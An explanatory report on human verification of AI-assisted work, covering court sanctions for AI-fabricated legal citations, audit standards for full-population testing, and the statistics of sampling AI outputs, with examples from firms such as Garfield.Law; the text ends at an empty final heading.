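Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the standard database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. Most entries involve fake cases, but others involve false quotations or real cases that do not support the point they are cited for. According to Vaquill, the database had 2,184 entries on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) found 2,203 entries in a public tracker the same month, 1,264 of them from 2026.

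People without a lawyer account for 885 of the US entries. Lawyers account for 587, and their numbers have risen steeply:

| Year | US entries involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 10 October | 361 |

Part of this rise must come from better detection, since judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for fake citations. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) doubts that better detection explains much, because it should also have turned up more cases from 2023 and 2024. But that argument depends on people going back over old filings, which they have little reason to do, so fake citations in closed cases will probably stay unnoticed.

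More lawyers are also using AI. *Texas Supreme Court Weighs New Rules To Tackle AI Misuse* (LaRowe, 2026) reports a Texas bar survey which found that use there had more than doubled since 2024. If use doubled nationally and nothing else changed, the 14 cases of 2024 would have become about 28. Heavier use by each lawyer, less careful checking and better detection could all have contributed to the rest of the increase, but the database doesn't show how much each one did. It also counts decisions, not filings, so nobody knows what share of AI-assisted briefs contain a fake.

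The tools did not improve steadily. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and looked up their more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were fake, compared with 1.2% from the best model of 2024 and 6.6% from GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to verify.

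Opposing lawyers and judges probably miss many fake citations. In a California dispute over custody of a dog, one lawyer cited two invented cases, and the opposing firm repeated them in a draft order that the judge signed. The law professor Eugene Volokh told the Los Angeles Times that he suspects thousands of such citations have gone unnoticed.

### What courts do when they find one

Many courts only warn the lawyer. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, Vaquill counted 158 with a payment of more than $1 and 116 with a professional sanction, such as a referral to the bar. The payments, which include fines and the other side's legal fees, had a median of $3,000. The largest was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*.

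Judges tend to punish evasion more than the original mistake. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In June the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers and suspended them for six months, and made a similar remark about admitting the use of AI. In the Oregon case, a corrected filing omitted the fake citations but kept the legal claims they had supported, which the court called a coverup.

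Courts can penalize the client as well as the lawyer. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, 14 of the 60 cases in one brief did not exist, and the lawyer filed more fake citations after the judge had warned him. In February 2026 she entered judgment against his client, and in October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,878 in fees and costs. He said he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026). A Louisiana lawyer whose law clerk had found false quotations in a draft asked Claude to fix them, then filed the result without reading it. He had to pay $1,000 and take a three-hour course, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

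England's leading case is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, a High Court judgment of June 2025 that covered two incidents. In the first, a barrister cited five non-existent cases in a homeless man's claim against a council. In the second, a solicitor relied on legal research by his own client, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators. It thought the barrister's conduct was serious enough to justify contempt proceedings but decided against them, and warned that lawyers in later cases should not expect the same leniency.

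The judges also concluded that guidance to lawyers was not enough. They wanted heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms to take practical steps to make sure people comply, and warned that courts would ask whether they had done so. Opinion 512 puts a similar duty on American managers. English cases have continued since, and in November 2025 a tribunal referred another lawyer to a regulator over an invented case.

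### Who is tempted to skip the check

If a brief cites 30 authorities and each takes six minutes to check, checking them all takes three hours. A lawyer with six hours a day for checking could therefore sign two such briefs a day. Six minutes is enough to find the case, confirm the quotation and read the passages around it. Reading every opinion in full, as the Brooklyn judge's words seem to require, could take several times as long.

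Before AI, much of this checking happened during the research, because a lawyer had to find a case and read some of it in order to cite it. If software now drafts the brief in minutes, the three hours of checking become a separate task at the end, often just before a deadline. A lawyer who bills by the hour can charge for that time, though the client may object. A lawyer who works for a fixed fee, or is paid only after winning, earns nothing extra for it. Solo practitioners, unlike large firms, have no junior lawyer to do the checking. Liu and colleagues found that lawyers caught with fake citations often plead lack of time, but Charlotin's database does not record firm size, so it cannot show whether solo practitioners skip the check more often.

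Many people without a lawyer have no subscription to a legal database and do not know that AI invents cases, so they may be unable to do in three hours what a lawyer can.

The risk of skipping the check depends on the tool. If each citation has a 1.2% chance of being fake, as in the best model Liu and colleagues tested, and errors are independent, a brief with 30 citations has about a 30% chance of containing at least one fake. At a rate of 6.6%, the chance is about 87%. With the better tool, a lawyer who never checks will file a brief with no fake citations about 70% of the time, and may conclude that checking is a waste of time.

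Fines do little to change that conclusion. If the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, the three-hour check costs $900. If courts caught every fake and always imposed the median payment of $3,000, the expected cost of skipping the check with the better tool would be about $930 (31% × $3,000), barely more than the cost of the check. If courts imposed a payment in only 27% of the cases they caught, as in the US lawyer entries, the expected cost would fall to about $250, and undetected fakes would lower it further. The larger deterrents are suspension, losing the case and having the incident come up in searches of the lawyer's name for years.

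Software could shorten the check. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked AI agents with access to legal databases to find them. The best agent caught 84% of the errors. It reliably caught cases that did not exist, but it found only 53% of wrong page references and 83% of misrepresented rulings. Its overall score implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms, and that share would be higher in practice because real briefs contain fewer errors than the test did. A tool like this can help a lawyer decide which cases to look up first, but someone still has to read each case to know whether it supports the argument. Checking only a sample of the citations, as lawyers do when they search large collections of documents for evidence, would not be enough, because one invented case in a brief breaches Rule 11 even if all the others are real.

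### Do certification orders add anything?

Critics object that a lawyer who certifies a human check promises only what Rule 11 already requires. Someone who signs a brief without reading its cases may well sign the certification without reading them. Rules that differ between judges also add work for careful lawyers, and the scholars Law360 interviewed worried that the orders would discourage lawyers and self-represented people from using AI.

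Supporters reply that the orders give notice. An instruction to look up every case is clearer than a requirement of "reasonable inquiry," and a self-represented person may never have heard of Rule 11. Notice also makes punishment easier. The *Flycatcher* judge held that a court acting on its own initiative must find bad faith before punishing a lawyer, and lawyers who recently certified that they had checked a filing cannot easily claim they didn't know they had to.

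The argument that these orders give notice was stronger in 2023, when lawyers could plausibly say they had never heard of AI inventing cases. After three years of publicity, few can say that, and the Louisiana judge wrote that ignorance "is no longer an excuse". The argument is still good for people without a lawyer, who make up most of the US entries, provided they see the order before they file.

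Some cases support the critics' worry about empty certificates. *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) excerpts a New York case, *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, in which a lawyer had to explain fake cases in two briefs. She swore that she manually checks case names and citations against the original sources. The judge found this claim obviously false for these briefs, because a check would have exposed the fakes at once, and sanctioned her $2,500. In another case, an Indiana court let a self-represented man file a "Case Law Verification Index", which contained more invented material.

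The strictest certificate is in the Western District of North Carolina, which began requiring a statement with every brief that AI had not helped prepare it. Charlotin still lists a November 2025 order there requiring a lawyer to explain a filing with an apparently invented case and a false quotation. One such filing does not show that the rule has failed, since the rule may have prevented others.

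No published study appears to compare courts that have these orders with courts that do not. The National Law Review's *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards* supports the Tenth Circuit's proposal but concedes that the effect of such instructions is unproven. Comparing entries in Charlotin's database would not show whether the orders work, because a judge who cares enough to issue one probably also looks harder for fakes, and could end up with more recorded cases even if the order worked.

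A fair test would use a random sample of filings from courts with and without AI rules, including filings that drew no complaints. Florida would suit this test because its rule took effect on a single date, 15 July 2026. Researchers could look up the citations in a few thousand filings from before and after that date, and do the same in a state without such a rule. Confirming that the cited cases exist would take about 670 hours for 2,000 filings with 10 cases each, at two minutes per case.

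## What does an audit partner sign for when software tests every transaction?

Unlike a lawyer, who answers for every citation in a filed brief, an audit partner has never answered for every transaction in a company's accounts, because auditors have traditionally checked only some of them. Software can now compare every sale in a year's records with its order, delivery and payment, a method auditors call full-population testing. This doesn't change what the partner promises in the opinion, and it can leave people with thousands of mismatches to explain.

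### What the opinion certifies

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates audits of US-listed companies. Its standard on auditors' general responsibilities, *AS 1000*, requires the auditor to obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. A misstatement is material if it is large enough to matter to investors. Reasonable assurance is "a high level of assurance" but not absolute.

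A partner who signs a clean opinion is judging that the accounts as a whole are fair, not that every entry is right, so a company with thousands of trivial errors can still deserve one. The auditor should give a clean opinion only after gathering enough relevant and reliable evidence to support that judgment. An auditor who skipped this work would break the rules even if the opinion turned out to be right.

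In the United States, the audit firm signs the opinion. The firm must also tell the PCAOB which partner was responsible, identifying the partner by a unique 10-digit number.

### How the work reaches the partner

On a large audit, junior staff do most of the testing, and more senior staff review it before it reaches the partner. PCAOB's *AS 1201*, the standard on supervision, lets the partner delegate much of this review, but the help does not reduce the partner's responsibility. Before the firm releases its report, the partner must personally review enough of the file to determine that:

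- the team did the work as planned;
- the significant judgements were appropriate, and the team dealt properly with significant findings;
- the evidence supports the opinion;
- the team has identified and made the communications that the rules require.

A multinational company's audit may involve several firms, and one outside firm may help to supervise another. The partner who signs can then be responsible for tests that two other firms have already reviewed.

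A second senior auditor, the engagement quality reviewer, also examines the main judgements. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1220*, this reviewer may not make decisions for the team, and the partner remains responsible for the audit. Anyone who led either of the company's previous two audits generally cannot take the role, so that reviewers do not assess their own recent decisions.

Long before AI, audit partners were signing for work they had mostly not seen. Their job resembles supervising workers more than approving individual items, and it depends on each layer of the audit team passing the right problems upwards.

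### Matching every sale

A full-population test of sales might go like this:

1. The auditor obtains the company's sales ledger, orders, delivery records and payments as data files, and confirms that the ledger adds up to the sales figure in the accounts.
2. The auditor checks that the files are reliable, including whether the company altered anything it received from customers, carriers or banks.
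3. The auditor sets the matching rules, such as the same customer, the same quantity, delivery before the year-end and a payment within $1 of the invoice.
4. The software links the records through a shared reference, such as an order number, and applies the rules to every sale.
5. The auditor investigates the sales that fail, known as exceptions.
6. The auditor decides whether the results are sufficient evidence or whether the team needs other tests.

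Suppose the company invoices a customer $5,000 for 100 chairs on 30 December, delivers them on 3 January and receives the money in February. The customer, quantity and amount match across the records. But if the customer takes ownership on delivery, the sale belongs in the next year's accounts. Unless the auditor included a rule about dates, the software will pass this sale and every other sale with the same fault.

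Someone reading the paperwork for a sample of sales might notice the January date without planning to look for it. Software covers far more sales but runs only the checks the auditor thought to include, so the two methods can find different errors.

### What a clean match can miss

Records that match one another can still be false. A manager who invents a sale can also invent the order and the delivery note, and may be able to arrange a payment that appears to come from the customer. The software will pass the sale if the forged records are consistent.

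The best defence is evidence that did not pass through the company, such as confirmation that the auditor gets directly from the customer or bank. According to the PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024), all the data analysis tools that the six largest US audit firms reported for 2023 used data from the audited company, and only about 20% also used data from third parties.

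Some other problems also lie outside the test:

- A sale that the company never recorded is not in the ledger, so the auditor has to start from the deliveries to find it.
- The accounts include estimates, such as how much of the money customers owe will never arrive, and no document yet exists to match them against.
- A side agreement, such as an emailed promise to take the goods back, may change how the company should account for a sale that matches perfectly.

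Auditors asked the PCAOB whether a test that covered every item and found no exceptions would be enough evidence by itself. The regulator declined to give a general answer, but said that an auditor who had matched every invoice to a shipment might still need to examine a sample of orders and payments that came from outside the company.

### Fifty thousand exceptions

Suppose the software checks 10 million entries and flags 0.5% of them. Reviewing those 50,000 exceptions at five minutes each would take about 4,200 hours. That is more than ten weeks of work for a team of ten, or almost 700 working days for a partner with six hours a day for review.

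An auditor checking 100 sales by hand instead, at 20 minutes each, would need about 33 hours. Testing every sale could therefore create more than 100 times as much human work as testing a sample, if somebody had to examine each exception separately.

Most exceptions are likely to be harmless, which makes the real misstatements harder to catch. If 50 of the 50,000 are real, staff will open about 1,000 files for each one. Experiments on the low-prevalence effect suggest that people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is that rare.

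Auditors therefore try to explain exceptions in groups. The PCAOB's example is a set of differences between invoices and payments, all caused by exchange rate changes. If the customers' contracts allow for the differences and the company accounted for them properly, the auditor may be able to test the group together. Exceptions with nothing in common may need separate investigation.

The 50,000 exceptions might divide as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

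| Likely explanation | Exceptions | Check | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate changed before payment | 30,000 | Software recalculates each one, and staff check 60 by hand | 5 |
| Goods arrived in several deliveries | 12,000 | Software adds up the deliveries, and staff check 60 by hand | 5 |
| Bank deducted a fee | 6,000 | Software compares each difference with the fee, and staff check 60 by hand | 5 |
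| No common explanation | 2,000 | Staff investigate each one | 167 |

The total falls from about 4,200 hours to about 180, plus the time to work out the explanations. Any exception that still doesn't match after the recalculation has to be treated as unexplained.

The auditor can then rank the 2,000 by risk. A sale of $900,000 on the last day of the year, entered by a manager who rarely records sales, should come before a $40 difference in March. If the team has time for only the top 500, investigating them takes about 42 hours. The team then needs a good reason to believe the other 1,500 could not add up to a material misstatement.

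### Where judgement enters

Grouping and ranking replace thousands of small decisions with a few large ones, such as where to set the payment tolerance. A tolerance of $1 across 10 million entries could hide up to $10 million if every difference ran in the same direction. A tighter tolerance would produce more exceptions that the team would have to explain.

How the auditor defines each group matters just as much. If the auditor clears every small shortfall as a bank fee without comparing it with the actual fee, an employee could steal similar amounts unnoticed. Ranking by value puts a fraud spread over many small sales at the bottom of the list. PCAOB rules require auditors to consider whether exceptions, both individually and in combination, indicate a misstatement.

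A partner with ten hours for this test would therefore do better to question the rules and groups than to reopen 120 exceptions at five minutes each. Questioning them takes some understanding of the software, and a data specialist may have written the rules. *AS 1201* treats information technology specialists like other members of the team, so the partner has to make sure that someone properly supervises their work. A partner who signs after reading only a summary such as "all exceptions resolved" may be approving the work in name only.

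### The new US rules

The PCAOB's amendments on what it calls technology-assisted analysis apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. Most companies with a calendar financial year will receive their first audit opinions under the amendments in early 2027.

The regulator had found auditors who failed to check whether company data was reliable or did not properly evaluate the items their software had flagged. Others were reluctant to use the tools because they feared inspectors would object. The evidence on that fear is mixed, since few auditors in a Canadian survey cited regulation as an obstacle.

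Three changes matter most here. Auditors who investigate exceptions must determine whether the exceptions indicate misstatements or weaknesses in the company's controls. An auditor can use one test for several purposes, such as identifying risks and gathering evidence about them, only if the test achieves each purpose. Auditors must also evaluate the reliability of electronic information that a company received from outsiders and gave to the auditors.

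The amendments do not require auditors to use software and are not specific to AI. Fewer than 7% of the tools that the largest firms reported for 2023 used AI, blockchain or robotic process automation, which carries out repetitive computer tasks. Under the amendments, auditors still need the same amount of evidence whether or not they use the technology, according to the *Statement in Support of Technology-Assisted Analysis Amendments* from the SEC, the US securities regulator.

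Some commenters asked whether auditors must investigate every exception or may check a sample of them. The PCAOB left this to the auditor's judgement, as long as the evidence is sufficient, so whether a sample is enough depends partly on the mathematics of sampling.

### A check that the regulator softened

The rule on outside information, paragraph .10A of the standard on audit evidence, caused the most trouble. It lets auditors test either whether the company changed the information or the company's controls over it. To test the information, auditors can compare the company's data with the document the company originally received or with information they get directly from the outside source. Comparing the data with a forged original would not reveal the forgery, so only getting information directly from the source offers much protection against false documents.

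The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ) represents US audit firms. In a letter to the PCAOB, CAQ (2025) reported that its members still had questions about the paragraph and that some doubted they could comply with it.

The regulator, PCAOB, responded in September with its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025). According to CAQ (2025), an auditor may skip the separate testing after concluding that there is "no more than a remote possibility" that changes made the information unreliable. Inspectors will not treat the missing test as a violation. Two weeks later, PCAOB (2025) announced a set of worked examples.

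This may be a sensible way to avoid pointless tests of low-risk data. But the exemption depends on the auditor's own assessment of the risk, and if a dishonest manager has already deceived the auditor, the auditor is likely to think the risk is remote.

### Who certifies the software

In the UK, large audit firms approve automated tools centrally before audit teams use them, so a partner who relies on such a tool also relies on the colleagues who certified it.

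In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK audit regulator, published its first guidance on AI in audits, alongside a review of how the six largest firms certify their tools. Its announcement described AI tools as "moving beyond experimentation" in some audit work (FRC, 2025). The guidance adds no new requirements (Bloomberg Tax, *UK Accounting Firms Get First Guidance on Using AI in Audits*, 2025). It explains what firms should record about a tool, both centrally and in each audit's file. In the guidance's main example, AI looks for unusual accounting entries that might indicate fraud (XBRL International, *Auditing with AI?*, 2025).

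The FRC's *Certification of Automated Tools and Techniques* (2025) found that none of the six firms formally measured how the tools affected audit quality, according to Scottish Financial News' *FRC*. The firms mostly tracked how often staff used the tools, for licensing purposes, and only one had performance indicators for them.

Certification can show that a tool does what its designers intended, but it does not show whether audit teams find more misstatements when they use it or whether they wrongly dismiss its warnings. A firm could check both by planting known errors in test data and counting how many its teams catch.

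In 2026 the FRC added guidance on generative AI and AI agents. Its examples include summarising a company's board minutes and reviewing contracts to test when the company should record revenue, according to ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*. These tasks are harder to check than matching numbers. If a summary leaves out a sentence about a threatened lawsuit, the reader can't tell from the summary that it is missing. Firms can choose their own safeguards, but the human auditor is still ultimately responsible, according to ICAS's *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies*.

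### What inspectors found in 2026

Recent inspection results improved at the six largest US audit firms, according to Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. In October, PCAOB staff reported that audit quality had continued to improve in 2025 across a broad range of firms, according to Bramwell (2026), in *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*.

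The Canadian audit regulator, CPAB (2026), found significant problems in 23% of the 120 audit files it inspected in 2025, compared with 24% in 2024 and 34% in 2023. The drop from 2024 to 2025 is equivalent to about one file in 120, so most of the improvement since 2023 came in 2024. CPAB credits firms' emphasis on quality management. It also describes AI tools as a growing theme, with both opportunities and risks.

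None of these headline figures separates audits that relied on AI from audits that did not, so AI may have helped, made no difference, or caused problems that other improvements outweighed. Inspectors could learn more by recording which tools each team used and comparing the deficiencies in similar audits.

The rules may change again. In 2026 the PCAOB asked for comments on its priorities, and board member George Botic invited views on updating audit standards for AI, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026). The board's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, wants to consider using AI in its inspections.

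### How many audits one partner can lead

Neither *AS 1000* nor *AS 1201* limits how many audits a partner may lead at once. According to CAQ (2025), PCAOB staff have listed assessing a partner's capacity among good practices for firms taking on smaller public companies as new clients.

Studies conflict on whether busier partners do worse audits, and simple comparisons are hard to interpret. Firms may give more clients to their best partners, which would hide any harm from overload. Partners with many clients may also have smaller and simpler ones, so a count of clients measures workload poorly, as a count of scans does in radiology.

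Software could increase a partner's workload even if it makes each audit better. Suppose a partner has 1,500 hours a year for audits and needs 250 for each, which allows six. If software halves the junior staff's hours, the partner's 250 hours will probably fall by much less, because the partner spends most of them on judgements and significant findings. The firm then has spare staff and may ask the partner to lead nine audits, which leaves about 167 hours for each.

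Firms could instead spend the saved hours on difficult areas. An Australian study that the PCAOB cites found that data analysis had freed auditors' time for work that needs judgement. But the PCAOB also cites research suggesting that most companies would prefer a lower fee when their auditor uses more data analysis. A firm that passes all the savings on to its clients has no extra money for more of the partner's time.

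## Can checking a sample replace checking everything?

Auditors have traditionally judged a year of transactions by examining a small share of them. Someone who must sign off on more AI-written documents than anyone can read could likewise read a small sample and use the results to decide whether to release the rest. This saves a lot of reading and shows roughly how common errors are, but it leaves almost all of the errors in place.

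### How factories sample

Factories have never been able to test everything, partly because some tests destroy the product, so they test samples. In the 1920s Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories gave this practice a statistical basis, and engineers now call it acceptance sampling. An inspector draws a set number of items at random from a batch and counts the faulty ones. If there are few enough, the inspector accepts the batch. Otherwise the factory scraps it or checks every item.

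Suppose the inspector draws 80 items and accepts the batch if no more than one is faulty. The inspector will accept a batch with 1% faulty items about 81% of the time, and a batch with 5% faulty items about 9% of the time. Drawing more items, with a suitable limit on faulty ones, can make the inspector less likely to reject the better batch and less likely to accept the worse one.

The number of items in the sample matters much more than their share of the batch, so a reviewer can learn about as much from 80 items when the batch is a million as when it is 10,000. Sampling therefore appeals to people who sign AI work, because output can grow without adding to their reading. Rules that set a percentage, such as the US requirement to re-read 10% of normal smear slides, are weak because the sample shrinks with the batch. In the last phase of Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals, doctors will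 review 5% to 10% of renewals a month. At 5%, they would review 3,000 of 60,000 renewals but only 10 of 200. Even if 20% of the renewals were wrong, a sample of 10 would contain no errors about one time in nine.

### The rule of three

A cautious signer might release the work only if the sample contains no errors at all. Let p be the share of all outputs that contain an error. The chance that one randomly chosen output is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that n of them are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the error rate at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time, set

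(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If a sample of n outputs contains no errors, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 3/n, because a higher rate would produce an error-free sample less than 5% of the time. They call this the rule of three. The table assumes that each check takes ten minutes and that the system produces a million outputs.

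| Clean items in the sample | Error rate is below | Hours of checking | Errors that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 50 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 50,000 | 10 |

Reading all million outputs would take about 167,000 hours, so checking the sample in 500 hours saves a great deal of time. But 500 hours is still 83 working days for someone who reviews for six hours a day, and lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as long.

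The limit also rises quickly if the sample contains errors. With one error, the rule becomes about 4.7/n, so one error in 3,000 items means the error rate could be as high as 0.16%. To get back to 0.1%, the signer would have to read roughly 1,700 more items without finding another error.

### When the checker misses errors

The rule of three assumes that the checker notices every error in the sample. If the checker catches only a share s of them, a clean sample gives a weaker limit:

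p ≈ 3 / (n × s)

In the baggage-screening experiment, people missed 30% of rare targets. If a checker did the same, they would catch 70% of errors (s = 0.7), and 3,000 clean items would show only that the error rate is below 0.14%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 4,300 clean items and more than 700 hours.

An organisation can estimate s, the share of errors the checker catches, by planting known errors in the sample. If the checker finds 14 of 20, the estimate is 70%, but with so few planted errors the true figure could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. If it is 46%, the limit on the error rate for 3,000 clean items is about 0.22%.

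Under the formula, quick checks appear to be a better use of time than slow ones. Six ten-minute checks that each catch half of the errors count as three perfect checks, while an hour-long check that catches 95% counts as less than one. But quick checks never catch some errors, such as an omission from an AI summary when nobody compares the summary with the original. For these errors s is zero, so a clean sample sets no limit on how common they are. The signer therefore needs some checks against the original documents, even if they are slow.

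### Weighting the sample by risk

Suppose that 10,000 of the million outputs could do serious harm if they were wrong. A random sample of 3,000 would include only about 30 of these, so even if the sample contained no errors, about 1,000 of the 10,000 could still be wrong.

If the signer instead draws 1,500 at random from the dangerous outputs and 1,500 from the rest, and finds no errors, the signer can put an upper limit of 0.2% on the error rate in each group. That allows at most about 20 errors among the dangerous outputs and about 2,000 among the others. The signer accepts a looser limit on minor errors in exchange for a fifty times tighter limit on serious ones. This works only if someone can sort the outputs correctly before reading them.

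The sample must also be random within each group. If people read only the outputs software flags as doubtful, they will probably correct more errors per hour but learn nothing about the errors it did not flag. A signer who uses software this way still needs to check a random sample of the unflagged outputs.

### Elusion tests in lawsuits

Lawyers already rely on sampling when they search for evidence. In a US lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents for those the other side is entitled to see. Software ranks the documents by how likely they are to be relevant, and lawyers read the highest-ranked ones. To estimate how much they missed, they then read a random sample of the rest, a check called an elusion test.

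Suppose the lawyers have a million documents, find 90,000 relevant ones and discard 800,000. They read 1,500 of the discarded documents and find that 15, or 1%, are relevant. That suggests they missed about 8,000 in all, so the search found about 92% of the relevant documents (90,000 out of 98,000). Allowing for chance in the sample, the true figure is probably between 87% and 95%.

The 1% figure can be misleading on its own. If the search had found only 2,000 relevant documents, the same result would mean it had found 20% of all the relevant documents. The lawyers therefore have to compare the number of relevant documents they missed with the number they found.

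Sampling suits legal document review because the lawyer who signs the response certifies a reasonable search, not a perfect one. But a sample test gives every relevant document equal weight, even though one missed email can decide a case.

### Garfield.Law

Garfield.Law, England's first AI-based law firm, planned to move from checking everything to checking a sample. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised the firm in spring 2025 to help clients recover debts of up to £10,000. It charges £2 for a reminder and £7.50 for the formal letter that precedes a claim. Its language models work within limits set by a rule-based program that follows court procedure. According to the SRA, the system takes a step only if the client approves it, cannot propose case law, and operates under named solicitors who remain accountable. The SRA's *Register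 of licensed bodies (ABS)* lists Philip Young, a former commercial litigator who co-founded the firm, as its head of legal practice.

Young said he would check every document at first, then move to a "risk-based sampling approach" once he was confident in the results, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. He said in Law360's *AI-Powered Law Firm Sparks Debate On Legal Sector's Future* (2025) that the sampling would focus on higher-risk work. He expected software to sift the documents first and people to step in "only when there's a problem or a question mark". That plan would also need a random sample of the documents the software did not flag.

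Garfield appears not to have switched to sampling. In April 2026 Young said that users still approve every document and that a lawyer checks those created by language models before they go out (Thomas, *Future of law*, 2026). In June, Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* (2026) reported that the firm had won a trial "without a single lawyer handling the pre-trial work". Both accounts could be true if a lawyer checked documents that the software had prepared. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* covers the same case and mentions no move to sampling.

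The firm may not need to sample yet. By June, after a little more than a year, its users had started just over 600 claims. If each claim produced five documents that took ten minutes each to check, checking them all would take about 500 hours, or eight or nine hours a week. With ten times as many claims, the checking would occupy nearly three lawyers. It would also be hard to pay for, because a lawyer who spent ten minutes on each £2 reminder would bring in £12 an hour.

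Young told Thomas that lawyers rarely change what Garfield produces, so the human check "might be more a risk factor than a benefit". He gave no figures. Few changes could mean the documents are good or that the lawyers have stopped reading closely. Planting errors in the documents would help show which.

Before it can sample, the firm also has to decide how many errors are acceptable. In the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law*, Young said the SRA considered it good enough to perform at least as well as a reasonably competent human. To apply that standard, somebody would first have to measure how often competent solicitors make serious mistakes. If they make one in every 100 letters, a sample of 300 letters with no serious mistakes would meet the standard. If they make one in every 1,000, the sample would need to be 3,000.

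### Auditing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose sampling what people understand about the work instead of the work itself. Their "comprehension audits" are meant for companies that develop the most advanced AI. Independent auditors would choose an experiment, a change to how a company trains its models, or another piece of research, which might consist of hundreds of commits. They would study the code and records, then call the people responsible at short notice to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes.

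Those people would have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They could use AI to find and display material, but not to answer questions. At least one of them would need to thoroughly understand each important aspect of the design, code and process. They would not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because specialists generally cannot.

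If the team failed, the company would have to pause the release of any system that depended on the work until the team could show that it understood the work. Repeated failures could cost a whole unit its authority to release anything. Individuals would not face discipline, in the hope that they would answer honestly.

Bodkin and colleagues use the same mathematics as the rule of three to calculate how many random audits the company would need to find a failure. If a quarter of its projects would fail, 17 audits would find at least one failure 99% of the time. If only 5% would fail, the company would need 90 audits to be as sure, and 17 would find a failure only 58% of the time. These figures hold only if failures are independent. Auditors who took several projects from one team would learn less from each one, because the team's members probably share habits.

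Random audits might also improve work that the auditors never see, because anyone could be asked to explain their own work. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

The proposal has several weaknesses, some of which they acknowledge:

- No company has tried it, and the grading standards are immature.
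- Few organisations have the expertise to do the audits, and they would depend on a handful of AI companies for access and perhaps income, so they might hesitate to fail anyone.
- People could study the work after being called, although the short notice limits this.
- A team can explain its design perfectly and still have missed a bug, so a pass is not evidence that the work is correct.

Comprehension audits would therefore have to supplement sampling for errors. They check whether anyone could repair the system if it broke, which error counts don't measure.

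### What a clean sample cannot rule out

Sampling is a poor way to catch rare, severe errors. If one output in 100,000 contained a fatal mistake, a sample of 3,000 would contain none 97% of the time, though a million outputs would contain about ten. The signer needs another protection against these errors, such as reading every item of the most dangerous kind. Software can also test every item for a particular fault, as audit tools do with transactions, but only if somebody has thought of that fault.

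Errors that repeat across cases cause a different problem. In February 2026 the SRA authorised LawFairy, a firm that uses encoded rules to work out whether people qualify for visas and citizenship, and flags cases that need human judgement. Sönke Lund, who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, told Thomas that the rules might not identify a case that falls under an exception. A rule-based program would repeat that error whenever the exception applied, while a human adviser might make it only once.

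If a missed exception affects one applicant in 2,000, a sample of 300 has an 86% chance of containing no such case, and a sample of 3,000 has a 22% chance. Among a million applicants, 500 would get the same wrong answer. But once somebody finds one of these errors, the firm can search for all the others and correct them together. A signer who finds an error in a sample should therefore look for its cause before treating it as an error rate of one in 3,000.

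A sample also gives no evidence about a system that has since changed. If a developer updates its model four times a year and the signer checks 3,000 items each time, the checking takes 2,000 hours a year. The signer can reduce that time by running the new version on the old sample and reading only the cases where its decision differs. That works for a yes-or-no decision about a visa, but less well for letters, because the wording may change every time. It also misses problems with new kinds of cases. A firm that buys its AI from a supplier should at least make sure that the supplier cannot change the model without telling the firm.

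Sampling is hardest to justify where the signer owes a duty to each client or patient. A low average error rate doesn't help a patient who gets the wrong drug. According to Mondaq's *Ayinde v Haringey*, the English court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work. A lawyer who checks 300 citations out of 30,000 has not done this for the other 29,700. Garfield avoids the problem by not proposing case law, and lawyers searching for evidence avoid it because they owe the other side a reasonable search of the collection as a whole.

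Where the duty is to take reasonable care, a well-designed sample might be enough, especially if it finds more errors than a tired person reading everything would. Garfield's clients also review their own documents, which helps with facts such as the amount owed. But most clients cannot tell whether a document gets the law right, and the person who receives a mistaken demand for money is not the firm's client.

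### What the signer certifies

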